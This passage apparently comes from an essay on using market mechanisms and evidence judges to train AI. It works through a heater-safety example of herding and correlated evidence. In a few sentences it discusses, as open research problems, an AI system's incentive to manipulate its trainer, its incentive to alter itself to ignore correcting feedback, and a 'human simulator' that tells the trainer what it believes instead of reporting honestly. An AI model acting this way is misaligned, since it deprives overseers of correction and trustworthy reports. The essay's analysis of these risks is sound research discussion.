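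The deductive process can safely have unlimited money because it never revises a verdict, so it never has to return money it has moved from those who were wrong to those who were right. Demski suspects that other judges could also have unlimited money if nobody can exploit them, but there is no suitable definition of "exploit". The definition from logical induction is too strict because it rules out every judge who enforces a fixed set of prices on all sentences, and such a judge seems harmless.

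No theorem yet guarantees what a system learns when any claim can receive feedback, though Demski expects a modified version of the logical induction criterion to provide one. It is also unknown whether one design can remove both a system's incentive to manipulate its trainer and its incentive to change itself so that it ignores feedback it wrongly considers corrupt. Demski would also like a theory that distinguishes a trader acting as a judge, spending money to make prices right, from one speculating on what others will pay. People make this distinction themselves when they decide to trust the deductive process.

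Demski mainly intends the approach for training AI on questions where the final answer is as doubtful as the arguments for it. A proof checker can verify a model's proof, but there is no equivalent for philosophical questions. An intuition about such a question can be evidence against a theory, but a good enough theory can also be evidence that the intuition was wrong. Demski wants a system that allows correction in both directions, which a fixed answer key does not.

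### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose a laboratory reports that a heater is safe, and its reports are right 70 percent of the time. Four people read the report and trade in turn in a self-resolving market that starts at 50 percent. Each assumes that the others have run separate tests, so the price rises to 70, 84, 93 and finally 97 percent, although the evidence supports only 70. In fact the heater is dangerous. A fifth participant discovers that the laboratory never switched the heater on, and now puts the chance that it is safe at only 10 percent.

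| What decides the payment | Staying at 97% | Reporting 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A test that shows the heater is dangerous | $0 | +$340 |
| A last report of 97% | $0 | −$210 |

The fifth participant loses money by being right. Later participants might learn from the report of 10 percent or dismiss it. *Carroll Mechanisms* describes a population that splits into two groups with different starting assumptions. If the last participant comes from the first group, they can treat the second group's reports as invalid and ignore them.

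A report of 10 percent makes money only if the last report is likely to be below about 60 percent. The market therefore rewards people for correcting a mistake to the extent that they expect others to discover it too. The 2024 blog post gives an example where this can be useful: whether a social media site should have suppressed claims in 2020 that COVID came from a laboratory. Nobody has settled the question, but people know more now than they did then, so traders in 2020 would have had a reason to predict today's opinion. According to the post, such markets are likely to work badly for the risk that AI destroys humanity without warning, because no better informed trader would arrive in time.

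Lehmann notes that honest forecasts remain the best strategy if the organiser pays only for questions that somebody eventually checks, however few. An organiser who tested one heater in a hundred, and multiplied the payments by 100, would give the fifth participant an average gain of $340 for reporting 10 percent. Sometimes taking an action that a decision market has rejected is the same remedy. It doesn't help with claims that nobody can ever check.

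An evidence market handles the copied report better. Four people who submitted the same laboratory report would get credit for one piece of evidence, since the judge rejects duplicates. The fifth participant could submit proof that the heater was off and would earn money if the judge accepted it. One person can therefore correct a mistake that all the other traders share, unless the judge shares it too. If the judge rejects the proof, the participant can risk money on a challenge, but the same judge hears it.

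The rule for settling the market can also fail when many pieces of evidence share a flaw. Suppose 99 laboratories tested the heater with the same faulty kind of thermometer and found it safe. The judge may accept all 99 tests because they are separate. Another piece of evidence then shows that the thermometers were faulty. It ought to cancel the other 99, but under the rule it counts as one piece against 99. At a temperature of 0.1, the market would settle on "dangerous" less than once in 10,000 times. The judge could throw out the 99 tests, but the time for challenging them may have passed.

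With complete feedback, a trainer who knows that the heater is dangerous can correct the system at once, even if every existing trader believes it is safe. But a trainer who shares the mistake will enforce it, and a trader who has discovered the danger will lose influence unless some later observation pays out on a related claim. As in Byrnes's observation about predictions that training leaves open, training counteracts the trainer's mistaken correction where evidence would contradict it, but not on a claim that is never settled.

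The trainer also can't easily remove the human simulator. A new trader can cancel the human simulator's trades by making the opposite ones, but in every case that people can check, the honest reporter makes the same trades, so they would be cancelled too. Where the two differ, the human simulator is the one that agrees with the trainer. To tell them apart, the trainer would have to examine how each reaches its answers.

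Several judges with limited money offer more protection than one with unlimited money, if their errors differ. If one judge relies on the laboratory and another on fire statistics, their disagreement will show in the trading, and neither can set the price alone. Giving a judge unlimited money is safe only on the condition that it never changes its mind, but that condition also means nobody can correct it. This does no harm when the judge checks proofs, because a theorem stays proved, but a judge that had declared the heater safe would keep buying at a dollar even after the heater had caused a fire.
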